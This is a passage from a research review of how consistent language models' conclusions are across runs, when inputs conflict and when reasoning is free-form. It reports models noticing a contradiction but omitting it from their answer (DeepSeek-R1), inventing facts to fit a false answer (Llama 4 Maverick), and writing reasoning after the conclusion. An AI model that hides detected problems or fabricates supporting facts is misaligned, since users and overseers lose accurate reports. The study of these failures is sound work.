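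Some of these changes were slight. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two verdicts, so a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other counted as a win. Treating such narrow wins as ties lowered the figure only to 19.3%. Outcomes changed much less often, on 2.0–7.0% of prompts, when the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. Some of the judge's no-reasoning prompts also omitted other instructions, so the difference may not be due to the reasoning alone.

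*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found less variation. In a pilot with 50 Arena-Hard prompts and ten runs on each, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a mean flip rate of 6.4% at temperature 0. All the flips came from ten prompts, on which the flip rate was 32.2%. The full experiment compared ten models with a fixed baseline. The mean flip rate was 4.94% over 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 5.29% over 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark. About 13% of the comparisons received different verdicts across runs, and the flip rate on those was roughly 40%.

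Ayyagari picked these comparisons because their verdicts had changed, so neither the 32% nor the 40% should be read as the flip rate to expect on balanced evidence. With ten runs, a single dissenting verdict already produces a flip rate of 20%, so a group chosen this way could not have had a low rate.

The flip rate depended heavily on the judge. On Arena-Hard, it was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.71%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud platform from reusing stored replies.

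*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks included recognising unsafe requests, toxic statements and AI-written text, and the researchers selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. To test "mechanical consistency", they repeated the prompt exactly, added a string of 64 random characters, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments, leaving the substance of the prompt unchanged. They then counted how often the verdict differed from the model's first one.

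Averaged over the three tests, the rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 9% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. These rates are low for items selected as uncertain, perhaps partly because half of the tasks used a five-point scale on which only moves of two or more points counted. The OpenAI and Anthropic models also ran with their reasoning mode off, so their results provide little evidence about long chains of thought.

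In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) deliberately chose 29 pairs of answers that were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when judged separately. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of runs disagreed with the most common verdict. For each model, the figure was 6% or less on at least half of the pairs but reached 56% on one, which is possible because the models could also declare a tie. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the variation may be a response to the order.

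### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Suppose 20 runs on the delivery file split 14–6 for "after". The table shows how each study's measure would score that one result.

| Study | Runs per item | What the percentage counts | Score for a 14–6 split | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | 20 at temperature 0 | Questions with any disagreement | One unstable question | 10.6–50.4% |
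| Ayyagari | 10 at temperature 0 | Chance that two runs disagree | 44% | 0.13–9.71% |
| Yorke | 3 at temperature 0 | Chance that two runs disagree | 44% | 21.2% |
| *Jagged Judges* | 10 exact repeats, plus altered prompts, mostly at temperature 0 | Verdicts that differ from the first | 32% or 74% | 2–9% |
| Yagubyan | 50 at temperature 1 | Runs that go against the majority | 30% | 13.6% |

The *Jagged Judges* score depends on which run comes first. If the first run concludes "after", 6 of the other 19 runs differ from it (32%), and if it concludes "before", 14 do (74%). The average over all possible first runs is 44%, the same as the flip rate. Yagubyan uses "flip rate" to mean the share of runs that disagree with the majority, which for a two-way split is always lower than the flip rate as defined here.

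Yorke's 21.2% and Ayyagari's 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro are both chances that two runs disagree on Arena-Hard, but they are hard to compare. The studies used different judges and different versions of the benchmark, and each of Yorke's outcomes combined two verdicts. Yorke also compared two closely matched models, whereas Ayyagari compared ten models with a 2023 version of GPT-4, which probably made many of the comparisons one-sided.

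### Close calls, clear calls and the missing clean inputs

If balanced evidence makes conclusions vary, they should vary less as one side becomes stronger. Yorke tested this by taking the judge's margin of preference from one run and counting how often the outcome changed between the other two. It changed on 43.4% of prompts with a margin of zero, 33.8% with the smallest nonzero margin, and 17.6%, 4.3% and 5.5% at the three larger margins. Because the margin came from a separate run, the pattern is not simply a result of selecting the prompts that changed.

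*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes a similar result for Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. Over five runs on one dataset, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, and in every such case the average probability was within 0.1 of 50%. This is weaker evidence than Yorke's, because a verdict that depends on crossing 50% will change most often near that line. Luna, a language model that also served as a judge, repeated its own verdict on 71 of 82 items.

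Tasks that a fixed rule decides are at the other extreme. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models selected genes from a data table using a statistical threshold, and repeated runs typically returned identical lists, though not always correct ones. This task requires no weighing of competing considerations, but it is also so unlike a legal dispute that the difference in stability could have many other causes.

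Most of these studies lack a matched set of clean inputs. In the legal-question study, every case came from a divided court, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would have been unstable on far fewer than 43% of unanimous decisions or on almost as many. Yagubyan tested only close contests, and *Jagged Judges* filtered out the easier items. Yorke compared close calls with clear ones, but with different prompts, which may also have differed in length, subject or difficulty. Posner and Saran's eight versions are closely matched, but all contain the dispute between the two briefs.

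The kind of conflict matters too. The legal questions involve agreed facts and arguments that support different outcomes, while the sources in the delivery file disagree about the facts themselves. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could have obtained a rough baseline by running unanimous decisions through the same procedure. Without one, we don't know the first half of the restoration formula, which is the extra flip rate that conflict causes under free-form reasoning.

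## What models do when inputs contradict each other or lack a fact

A flip rate measures how often conclusions change, but not how a model dealt with the defect in its input. A model that answers "before" on all 20 runs of the delivery file may have considered the guard's account and rejected it, or ignored it. To tell these cases apart, researchers plant a known contradiction or gap in the input and read the response.

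### Five responses to the delivery file

A model might handle the disagreement between the gate log and the guard in any of these ways:

| Behaviour | On the delivery file |
|---|---|
| Missing the conflict | The model compares 21:02 with 21:10 and answers "before". Neither its reasoning nor its answer mentions that the guard disagrees. |
| Noticing it but not reporting it | The reasoning mentions that the log and the guard disagree, but the answer is just "before". |
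| Choosing a side without a reason | The model mentions both accounts and goes with the log, without explaining why. |
| Reconciling the sources | The model assumes that the clock still runs twelve minutes slow. The truck then entered at 21:14, which fits both the log and the guard's account. |
| Abstaining | The model answers "cannot tell" or asks for the phone record. |

These behaviours can overlap. A model might notice the conflict, choose a side without a reason, and mention neither the conflict nor the choice in its answer. It can also choose a side and give a reason, such as the clock's known fault. Reconciling the sources is sensible if the answer states the assumption about the clock, but misleading if it presents that assumption as fact.

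Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, sorted responses in a similar way, labelling them by hand. They prompted Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet to reason step by step through 120 questions, each with two passages that supported different answers. In one pair, the first passage gave a song's release year as 1995 and the second gave it as 2002. Haiku chose one answer without a reasonable explanation 38% of the time and Sonnet 24%. The other common responses were to abstain or to accept both answers.

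Both models chose without a reason somewhat more often when they had favoured one of the answers before seeing the passages (46% against 35% for Haiku, and 28% against 21% for Sonnet). With only 120 questions, these differences could be due to chance. Both models are old, so the categories are more useful than the percentages.

### Contradictory premises

A model may have to work out what premises imply before it can notice that they contradict each other. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with fictional maps. The prompt gave distances and directions from one place to another that contradicted each other. For example, suppose B is 5 units east of A, C is 2 units east of B, and A is 3 units east of C. The distances from A through B and C back to A should add up to 0, but here they total 10 units east. The model had to give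 the direction of one place from another or report that the relations were inconsistent.

Over 380 samples, GPT-4o reported the inconsistency 15% of the time and the reasoning model o4-mini 98.95%. Lin and colleagues also tested the same models on a consistent map that they described in the same step-by-step way. The table gives the range of the error rates for east–west and north–south directions:

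| Model | Errors on the consistent map | Contradictory samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72–73% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26–27% | 58% |
| o1-mini | 6% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 0–3% | 99% |

GPT-4o could rarely follow the relations even when they were consistent, which probably explains most of its failure to notice when they contradicted each other. Lin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so a model that called almost every map inconsistent would have scored well. The 380 samples may also all come from a single contradictory map, since their other fictional maps have 20 places, which form exactly 380 ordered pairs.

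The prompt in that test invited models to report an inconsistency, which most prompts do not. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much such an invitation matters. They planted flaws in mathematics problems and gave the resulting 1,200 problems to 15 models. Half of the problems contained a contradiction, either between two premises or between the premises and a supposed consequence of them. The other half contained a worked solution with a mistake. Each model received every problem twice, once without and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. One of the 15 models, o3-mini, also judged whether each response identified the flaw.

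The instruction raised the share of flaws that GPT-4o reported from 11.0% to 57.4%, and the share that o4-mini reported from 4.0% to 74.2%. Without it, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, reported 40.5% of the flaws, although it reported more than 55% of the direct contradictions between premises. o4-mini reported the fewest flaws without the instruction, even though it had flagged nearly every contradictory map. The maps and the mathematics problems are different tasks, but o4-mini's 70-point increase was on the same problems, so it must come from the instruction.

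A model may detect a flaw in its input without reporting it in its answer. In one problem, Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the problem also gave the amount she used as 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 returned to this discrepancy repeatedly in its reasoning and identified it as a contradiction. It then concluded that the fraction was probably a deliberate distraction and used 182 yards. Its answer gave a total of 364 yards for Mariah and her grandmother, without mentioning the contradiction. Using 91 yards would have given a total of 273.

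Li and colleagues suspect the same thing often happened with o3-mini and o4-mini, whose scores were very low without the instruction and high with it. That is plausible, but the instruction may also have made the models look for flaws they would otherwise have missed.

The instruction also shortened DeepSeek-R1's responses to flawed problems. Among the easiest problems, its responses to flawed ones averaged 2,590 tokens without the instruction and 1,014 with it, compared with 956 for sound ones. Presumably the model could stop once it had found the flaw, instead of trying to make sense of the problem. The researchers never gave the instruction with sound problems, so they don't know how often it would lead a model to report a contradiction that isn't there.

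### Where the contradiction appears

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested whether the position of a contradiction matters. They gave 16 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) a chain of five rules with meaningless names:

- If X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on up to X5.
- X0 holds.
- X2 is false.

The model had to say whether X5 was true, choosing from "True", "False" and "Indeterminate". The benchmark counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Each prompt stated that X2 was false. To find the contradiction, a model had to derive X2 from the rules, because comparing that statement with the question about X5 would not reveal it. The statement came either before or after the rules, and each model saw 20 different prompts for each position. The prompts also contained irrelevant rules.

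Seven of the models were instruction-tuned and, in this test, gave short answers without a long chain-of-thought. Six never answered "Indeterminate" correctly, and the seventh did so once in 320 prompts. They usually followed the rules and answered "True" instead. Unlike GPT-4o on the maps, these models could do the underlying reasoning, since all seven were right every time on consistent chains of 128 rules.

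The nine reasoning models detected between 7.5% and 72.5% of the contradictions. Putting the contradictory statement last instead of first improved detection for some models but not all. Four of the smaller ones scored 25–35 points higher when it came last. A version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 8B, for example, went from 55% to 90%. Position made little difference to gpt-oss-20b, which scored 75% with the statement first and 70% with it last, and two other models did better when it came first. With only 20 prompts per position, an individual percentage could be off by about 20 points.

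These scores may understate how often the models detected the contradiction. The prompt did not include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when the premises contradicted each other, and in classical logic both "True" and "False" follow from contradictory premises. A model could therefore have detected the contradiction and still answered "True". The instruction-tuned models also had at most 128 tokens for their response, while the reasoning models had thousands, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from the difference in token limits.

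### Why missing a contradiction can look like consistency

Islam and colleagues ran each prompt only once, at temperature zero, so they did not measure variation between runs. If an instruction-tuned model failed to detect the contradiction in a prompt and therefore answered "True" on every run, it would get a perfect consistency score, with 100% stability and a flip rate of zero.

Now suppose that a model detects the contradiction in a share d of runs on one prompt. It answers "Indeterminate" in those runs and "True" in all the others. Two runs disagree when one detects the contradiction and the other does not, so the flip rate is

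F = 2d(1 − d)

As d rises from 0 to 0.5, the flip rate rises from 0 to 50%, then falls to 9.5% at d = 0.95 and to 0 at d = 1. Under these assumptions, a model that improves from never noticing the contradiction to noticing it half the time reaches the maximum flip rate, so it would appear to have got worse if judged by flip rate alone.

We can't tell from detection rates across different prompts whether a model gives the same result each time it runs the same prompt. gpt-oss-20b detected the contradiction in 29 of 40 prompts, or 72.5%. Its flip rate would be zero if it always detected those 29 and always missed the other 11, but about 40% if it had a 72.5% chance of detecting the contradiction on every run of every prompt.

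This matters for any test of whether a template restores consistency. A model that misses the contradiction can treat the contradictory input just like the clean one, in which case the contradiction doesn't raise its flip rate and the template has no lost consistency to restore. If a model starts with d = 0.5, a template can lower the flip rate either by helping the model notice the contradiction or by leading it to overlook the contradiction. An experimenter can distinguish the two by reporting how often the model detects the contradiction under each prompt, along with the false-alarm rate on clean inputs.

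### Weighing sources that disagree

A model that notices a conflict between sources still has to decide which one to believe. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* tested 12 models on questions that came with a set of text passages and a list of facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in the form "person, place of death, city". The researchers altered one of these two sources to support a wrong answer, and the prompt warned that the sources might conflict.

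On 802 questions that either source could answer alone, GPT-5.1, when prompted to answer directly, gave exactly the right answer 87% of the time if the sources agreed. This fell to 52% when the text was wrong and 32% when the database facts were wrong. With this prompt, the models generally relied more on the terse database facts than on the text.

Chain-of-thought prompting made the models rely more on the text. When the database facts were wrong, it improved the results of 11 of the 12 models, and o3-mini did only slightly worse. When the text was wrong, weaker models such as Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B made more mistakes with chain-of-thought, while GPT-5.1 and other strong models still benefited.

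One example involved Richard Nixon, who died in New York City. The database facts gave the right city, but an altered passage of more than 200 words placed his death in Los Angeles. When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave both cities. With chain-of-thought, it noted the disagreement, treated the passage as more reliable because it was more detailed, and gave only the wrong answer, "Los Angeles".

Detail is a poor guide to reliability when it is easy to add. If the guard's statement in the delivery case were two pages long, a model with the same tendency might favor it over the one-line gate log simply because it is longer.

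The weaker models seem to have shifted towards favoring the text, which helps when the text is right and hurts when it is wrong. The stronger models improved in both situations, so they must have done more than favor the text. However, the prompt did not identify the altered source, and a model could pick the correct one if it had learned in training where Nixon died. An investigator's model has no such prior knowledge of when a truck reached a warehouse, so chain-of-thought may help strong models less on private files.

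### Similar reasoning, opposite conclusions

When a model changes its answer, its written reasoning may change very little. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models 200 factual questions, each with a document that contained a false answer. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each counted twice, with reasoning mode on and off.) For the 100 questions about obscure subjects, the study compared two prompts. In one, the user cited the document after the model had answered. The other told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

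In 71 cases, the same model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The answer changed between prompts, not between repeated runs, and the conflict was between a document and what the model learned in training. These cases still let us compare the reasoning behind opposite answers to the same question.

Jeripity Venkata scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning in each pair were in meaning. The average was 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers, 0.817 for pairs with the same answer, and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Both times it wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. Once it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician and accepted the document's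 answer, and the other time it rejected that answer.

The study concludes that most of the reasoning is a "knowledge display" that stays much the same whatever the model decides. The measurements somewhat overstate how little the reasoning changes, because Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. Those phrases are some of the wording that indicates which source the model trusted.

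Similar reasoning can also validly support opposite conclusions. Two runs on the delivery file could agree on the log entry, the alarm, the guard's statement and the old note, and differ only on whether the clock was still slow. Each conclusion would follow from its own assumption about the clock, even though almost every sentence matched. A reader can find out why the model's conclusion changed by looking for the sentence where the two texts differ, which may be short.

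GPT-4o was an exception, as its reasoning did change noticeably with its answer, though this rests on only 12 pairs. Jeripity Venkata recommends paying more attention to a model's stated confidence than to its arguments. On the obscure questions, models that reported lower confidence were more likely to accept the false answer. But Claude often accepted the document with high confidence even when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge, so confidence isn't a dependable signal either.

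Some models invented facts to make a false answer fit. When the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that there was indeed a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, though no such village exists. This is dangerous in an investigation because an invented fact can hide the conflict. In the delivery file, for example, a model could falsely write that a technician had checked the clock that evening.

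### Evidence that changes after the reasoning

New evidence sometimes conflicts with reasoning a model has already done. Suppose the delivery file first contained only the gate log, and the model concluded "before". If the investigator then adds the guard's statement and the note about the clock, the earlier reasoning conflicts with the updated file.

Li, Shi and Li created this situation in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (October 2026). They prepared 1,100 questions, each with two versions of the supporting passages that led to different answers. For example, one pair gave different birthplaces for the television host Jimmy Fallon. A model reasoned from one version, and the researchers then replaced the passages with the other version and asked for a short answer, using two setups. In the continuation setup, the program placed the old reasoning in the model's own reasoning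 block, after the new passages, and the model answered immediately. In the separate-call setup, a new request contained the question, the old reasoning and then the new passages.

In the continuation setup, models repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6–87.0% of conflicts. When three of the models answered in a separate call instead, the share of answers that followed the new evidence rose by 29.9–60.6 points. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of questions, it rose from 24.0% to 78.0%. Putting the passages before the old reasoning in the separate call removed 60–91% of the increase for two of the three models.

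In a test on 638 pairs of passages, Qwen3-14B still repeated the outdated conclusion 73.6% of the time when told to check its old reasoning against the evidence and to follow the evidence if the two disagreed, compared with 72.2% without the instruction. When it reasoned again from the current evidence, with the old reasoning included as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence 86.6% of the time.

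The instruction to check probably failed because the model had no room to carry it out. With or without the instruction, it wrote only about nine tokens after the old reasoning, enough for an answer but not for a check. Such instructions may work better when the model can write out the check before it answers. Repeating an old conclusion makes a model look consistent when it should have changed its answer.

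### Missing facts

Models do not always abstain when a fact is missing. As mentioned earlier, DeepSeek-R1 tried to fill in missing premises. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues that found reasoning models respond to missing premises with long but ineffective answers.

Supplying the missing fact later may not correct a wrong answer. Li, Shi and Li had models reason about questions without the paragraphs needed to answer them. For the questions the models got wrong, they then added the right paragraphs but kept the old reasoning. This corrected at most 22.9% of the answers in the continuation setup and at most 48.9% with a separate call. Reasoning from scratch with the right paragraphs corrected 42.6–61.0%. If the driver's phone record turns up, the investigator should therefore start a new run instead of adding the record to the old one. They scored only whether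 answers were right, so a sensible abstention counted the same as a wrong guess.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 datasets that require abductive reasoning, which means finding a plausible explanation for incomplete evidence. The investigator needs a similar kind of reasoning. In one test, the model received 15–25 pieces of evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns and had to name the group behind it after each turn.

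In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group in every turn. It moved from a wrong first answer to a correct final one in only 7 episodes, and from correct to wrong in 2. Only 79 final answers were correct, so in at least 235 episodes the model gave the same wrong answer in every turn. The test did not allow it to abstain. The researchers had also turned off reasoning mode, or set it to the minimum for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the results don't show what the models would have done with a long chain-of-thought. Each episode ran only once, so the results don't measure variation between runs either.

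Other tests let the model ask for the missing information, for example by questioning a simulated patient. Only 35% of episodes began with a question or action that another model judged relevant to the correct answer. The final answer was right in 39.7% of those episodes and 16.6% of the rest. A good first question may have helped, but a model that understands a case is also likely to ask better questions. The share of relevant actions fell as the episodes went on, from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last one measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

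When the models had all the available evidence from the start, Salimi and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought. It often improved accuracy when the model had to connect several findings, and often reduced it when the model had to come up with an explanation of its own. The researchers then looked for contradictions that the models had left unresolved in their reasoning. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, divided each chain-of-thought into steps and counted the steps whose claim a later step contradicted without acknowledging it. The rate is

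unresolved contradictions = number of such steps / total number of steps

Suppose a model working on the delivery file writes in its second step that the gate clock is accurate, then writes in its sixth that the truck really entered at 21:14, without commenting on the change. The second step counts as an unresolved contradiction, so in a chain of eight steps the rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. The measure covers only contradictions in the model's own reasoning, so repeating that the log and the guard disagree would not count.

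Chains that ended in a wrong answer had higher rates of steps that were later contradicted than those that ended in a right one, and the difference was already present in the first steps. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest sign of an eventual error. But it can't serve as a warning while the model is still writing, because a step only counts once something later has contradicted it. Length may explain part of the difference, since longer chains were less accurate in this study and an early claim in a long chain has more text after it that could contradict it.

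The judge model also adds uncertainty because the researchers reviewed samples of its output but did not systematically measure its accuracy. Santano's scanner, which used a different model for a similar task, failed on this kind of fault.

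## Whether free-form reasoning causes the variation

According to the second premise, runs diverge because the model chooses its own steps. But they might also diverge because of how computers round numbers, or because the case is so close that no method would settle it. Prescribing the steps would remove neither of these causes.

### Rounding errors and other people's requests

Rounding can explain why GPT-4o and other models still changed their verdicts at temperature zero, where random sampling cannot. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum may depend on the order of the additions. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

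This matters because the additions do not always run in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why, drawing on 2025 work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the software divides up the sums. An identical batch may give identical results every time, but the investigator's prompt is grouped with different requests on each run.

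The discrepancies start out tiny, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how they spread through the layers of the network and from one token to the next. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that they change the text only when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

A long chain-of-thought contains more near ties than a one-word answer. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding changes the chosen token at one position in 1,000. An answer of 10 tokens then has a 1% chance of containing at least one change, and a chain of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Most changes would be harmless, but some would fall on forking tokens, where a different choice changes the direction of the answer. At temperature zero, then, rounding can introduce an initial difference that free-form reasoning amplifies.

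Engineers can remove the rounding differences. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes server software that produces identical outputs regardless of the batch, though with a tradeoff. At temperature zero, this would bring the flip rate to zero for any prompt. The investigator would get the same verdict every time, but the model would still have been close to giving a different one.

### Close cases and clear ones

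Some of the variation may come from the case being judged. In Yagubyan's experiment, verdict changes were concentrated in certain pairs of answers. For each judge, eight of the 29 pairs had a minority verdict in more than 20% of runs. The instructions were the same for every pair, so something about the pairs must have caused the difference.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tries to separate reasonable changes of verdict from unreasonable ones. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, and returned "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers reworded the policy in five ways. Three kept its meaning: they changed the sentence structure, substituted synonyms, or moved the exceptions into a section at the front. The other two changed the meaning slightly, for example by replacing "must not" with "should avoid". A case counted as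 ambiguous if its human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard.

Across four small models, 53–72% of the changed verdicts were "explainable", meaning the case was ambiguous or the rewording had changed the policy's meaning. Another 18–43% were "unreasonable", because the case was clear and the policy's meaning had not changed. Weng and colleagues treat 18–43% as an upper limit, since moving an exception may change which rule stands out. Without the rewordings that moved an exception, the range was 15.1–34.4%.

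The study's design makes it likely that ambiguity will seem to cause most changes of verdict, even if it doesn't. Half of the cases were ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the benchmark they came from, and changes after two of the five rewordings never counted as unreasonable. If ambiguity had made no difference and all five rewordings had changed equally many verdicts, about 30% of the changes would have been unreasonable (half of the cases times three-fifths of the rewordings). The actual figures were 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 29% for Gemini 3 Flash.

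Another comparison supports the same conclusion. On clear cases, the meaning-preserving rewordings changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdict 3.7 percentage points more often than simple repetition did. On clear and ambiguous cases together, the difference was 3.6 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences were 3.3 and 3.6 points. Simple repetition might itself change verdicts more often on ambiguous cases, but these figures would not show that.

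That repetition is the part of the study closest to the first premise. Two runs of an identical prompt at temperature zero gave different answers 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. All the larger effects came from rewording.

Whether people find a case ambiguous therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a model's verdict on it will change. The model's own margin of preference is a better guide, as Yorke's results showed. The cases with unstable verdicts also differ between models. For any two judges in Weng and colleagues' study, both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20% of the cases where at least one did. In one clear case, an agent had refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called this "unsafe" on every identical run, but "safe" when the policy's exceptions came first, so its consistent verdict of "unsafe" looks mistaken.

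### How far an early choice commits the rest

If free-form reasoning causes the variation, the likely mechanism is that an early choice of words constrains what follows. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, measured how much a partial chain-of-thought determines the answer. They had a reasoning model solve a problem, kept only the first part of its chain-of-thought and had the model write a new ending. Then they checked whether it reached the original answer again.

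The table gives their results for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It covers only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

| Share of the chain kept | Right answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.0% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 78.6% | 28.6% |
| 75% | 87.8% | 42.6% |

The more of the text the researchers kept, the more often the model reached the same answer again, so the written reasoning partly determines the conclusion. But no early sentence settled the answer, and even with three-quarters of a wrong chain kept, the model usually reached a different one. Across five models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, wrong answers recurred 14.0–61.7% of the time with that share kept, and right answers 45.0–95.5%.

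A fresh run would often have found the right answer, so the 73.0% in the first row does not measure what the opening quarter contributed. The increases down the columns, 14.8 points for right answers and 25.5 for wrong ones, are more informative. Part of these increases may come from chains in which the model had written its answer before the cut. A new mistake in mathematics rarely matches the old one because a wrong answer can be almost any number, but a wrong verdict would recur by chance much more often if the only choices were "before" and "after".

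These results seem to conflict with those of Scalena and colleagues, in which gpt-oss-20b typically reached its final confidence after 43–68% of its tokens. But Scalena and colleagues forced an immediate answer, while Iwase and colleagues let the model continue reasoning, and only on problems where its answers varied. A model that would answer "before" if interrupted may still reason its way to "after" if allowed to continue.

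Iwase and colleagues use the difference in reproducibility between right and wrong answers to improve majority voting. They don't claim to know why right answers are more reproducible, and they did not test questions without verifiable answers.

### Reasoning compared with answering directly

A more direct test of the second premise is to remove the reasoning and see whether the conclusions vary less. In Yorke's experiment, the judge's outcomes changed far less often when it gave its verdict without reasoning first.

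Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found a similar effect in several older models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), a Wharton School technical report. They gave eight models 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and ran each question 25 times per prompt. In one prompt they told the model to answer without explanation, and in another they told it to "Think step by step."

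Among the five models not trained to reason, the step-by-step prompt generally raised average accuracy. The gain was 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a statistically insignificant 4.4 for GPT-4o mini. But the share of questions that a model got right in all 25 runs fell significantly for three of the five, by as much as 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It rose by 10.1 points for Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the reasoning introduced occasional errors on questions the models could otherwise answer reliably.

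A little inconsistency can produce such a fall. If a model gets a question right 97% of the time, its chance of being right 25 times in a row is 0.97^25, or 47%, even though its flip rate on that question would be at most about 6%. The measure also doesn't distinguish consistent mistakes from inconsistency, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 25 times scores no better than one that guesses.

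The step-by-step prompt made little difference to the average accuracy of the three reasoning models, though the share of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in all 25 runs fell by 13.1 percentage points. These models reason without being asked, so the comparison does not test reasoning against no reasoning.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is a better test for newer models because it switches their extended thinking on and off. Its 100 questions are easy for people but contain a trap, such as whether to search online for help when the internet connection is down.

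| Model | Average accuracy | Right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking on | 80.3% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking off | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking on | 74.0% | 64% |

Thinking improved both measures slightly but did not clearly make answers more consistent across runs. The paper describes ten runs per question but reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three. Assuming three runs, GPT-5.4 answered 12–23 questions correctly in some runs but not others with thinking off, and 15–30 with it on. For Claude, the range was 10–19 in both modes. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

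Reasoning can also help a model recall facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) had 13 models answer factual questions eight times each at temperature 1, with and without reasoning. A model counted as knowing a fact only if most of its answers were right on each of four differently worded questions about it. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but did not know by this standard when answering directly. A model could meet the standard and still be wrong in three runs out of eight, so the result is more about accuracy than agreement between runs. The reasoning model o1 was more stable than GPT-4o on the split court decisions, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

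Nearly all these questions have a correct answer that the model can recall or work out, but the delivery file has no such answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) is closer to a case that requires weighing. Thinking reduced inconsistency between demographic groups in three of five leading models and increased it in none, but agreement between the models hardly changed. The models' thinking modes were not equivalent, since Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) also found that, under adversarial pressure, Qwen3-32B changed its answers more often with reasoning off. Neither result concerns repeated runs on identical input.

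Comparisons at temperature zero also hide indecision in direct answers. Suppose a model that answers immediately gives "after" a probability of 60% and "before" 40%. At temperature zero, it will output "after" almost every time. If it reasons first, tiny differences early in the text might lead 60% of runs to "after" and the rest to "before". The flip rate would rise from about zero to 48%, although the model was just as undecided without the reasoning. At temperature 1, the direct answers would also split 60–40, so the flip rates would be equal. Yorke ran the judge at temperature zero, so this may explain some of the extra variation with reasoning.

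### Reasons that come after the conclusion

In some cases, the model seems to reach its conclusion before it writes out its reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by cutting chains of thought short, as Scalena and colleagues later did. If the answer stays the same without the sentences that were cut, those sentences are probably a justification written after the fact.

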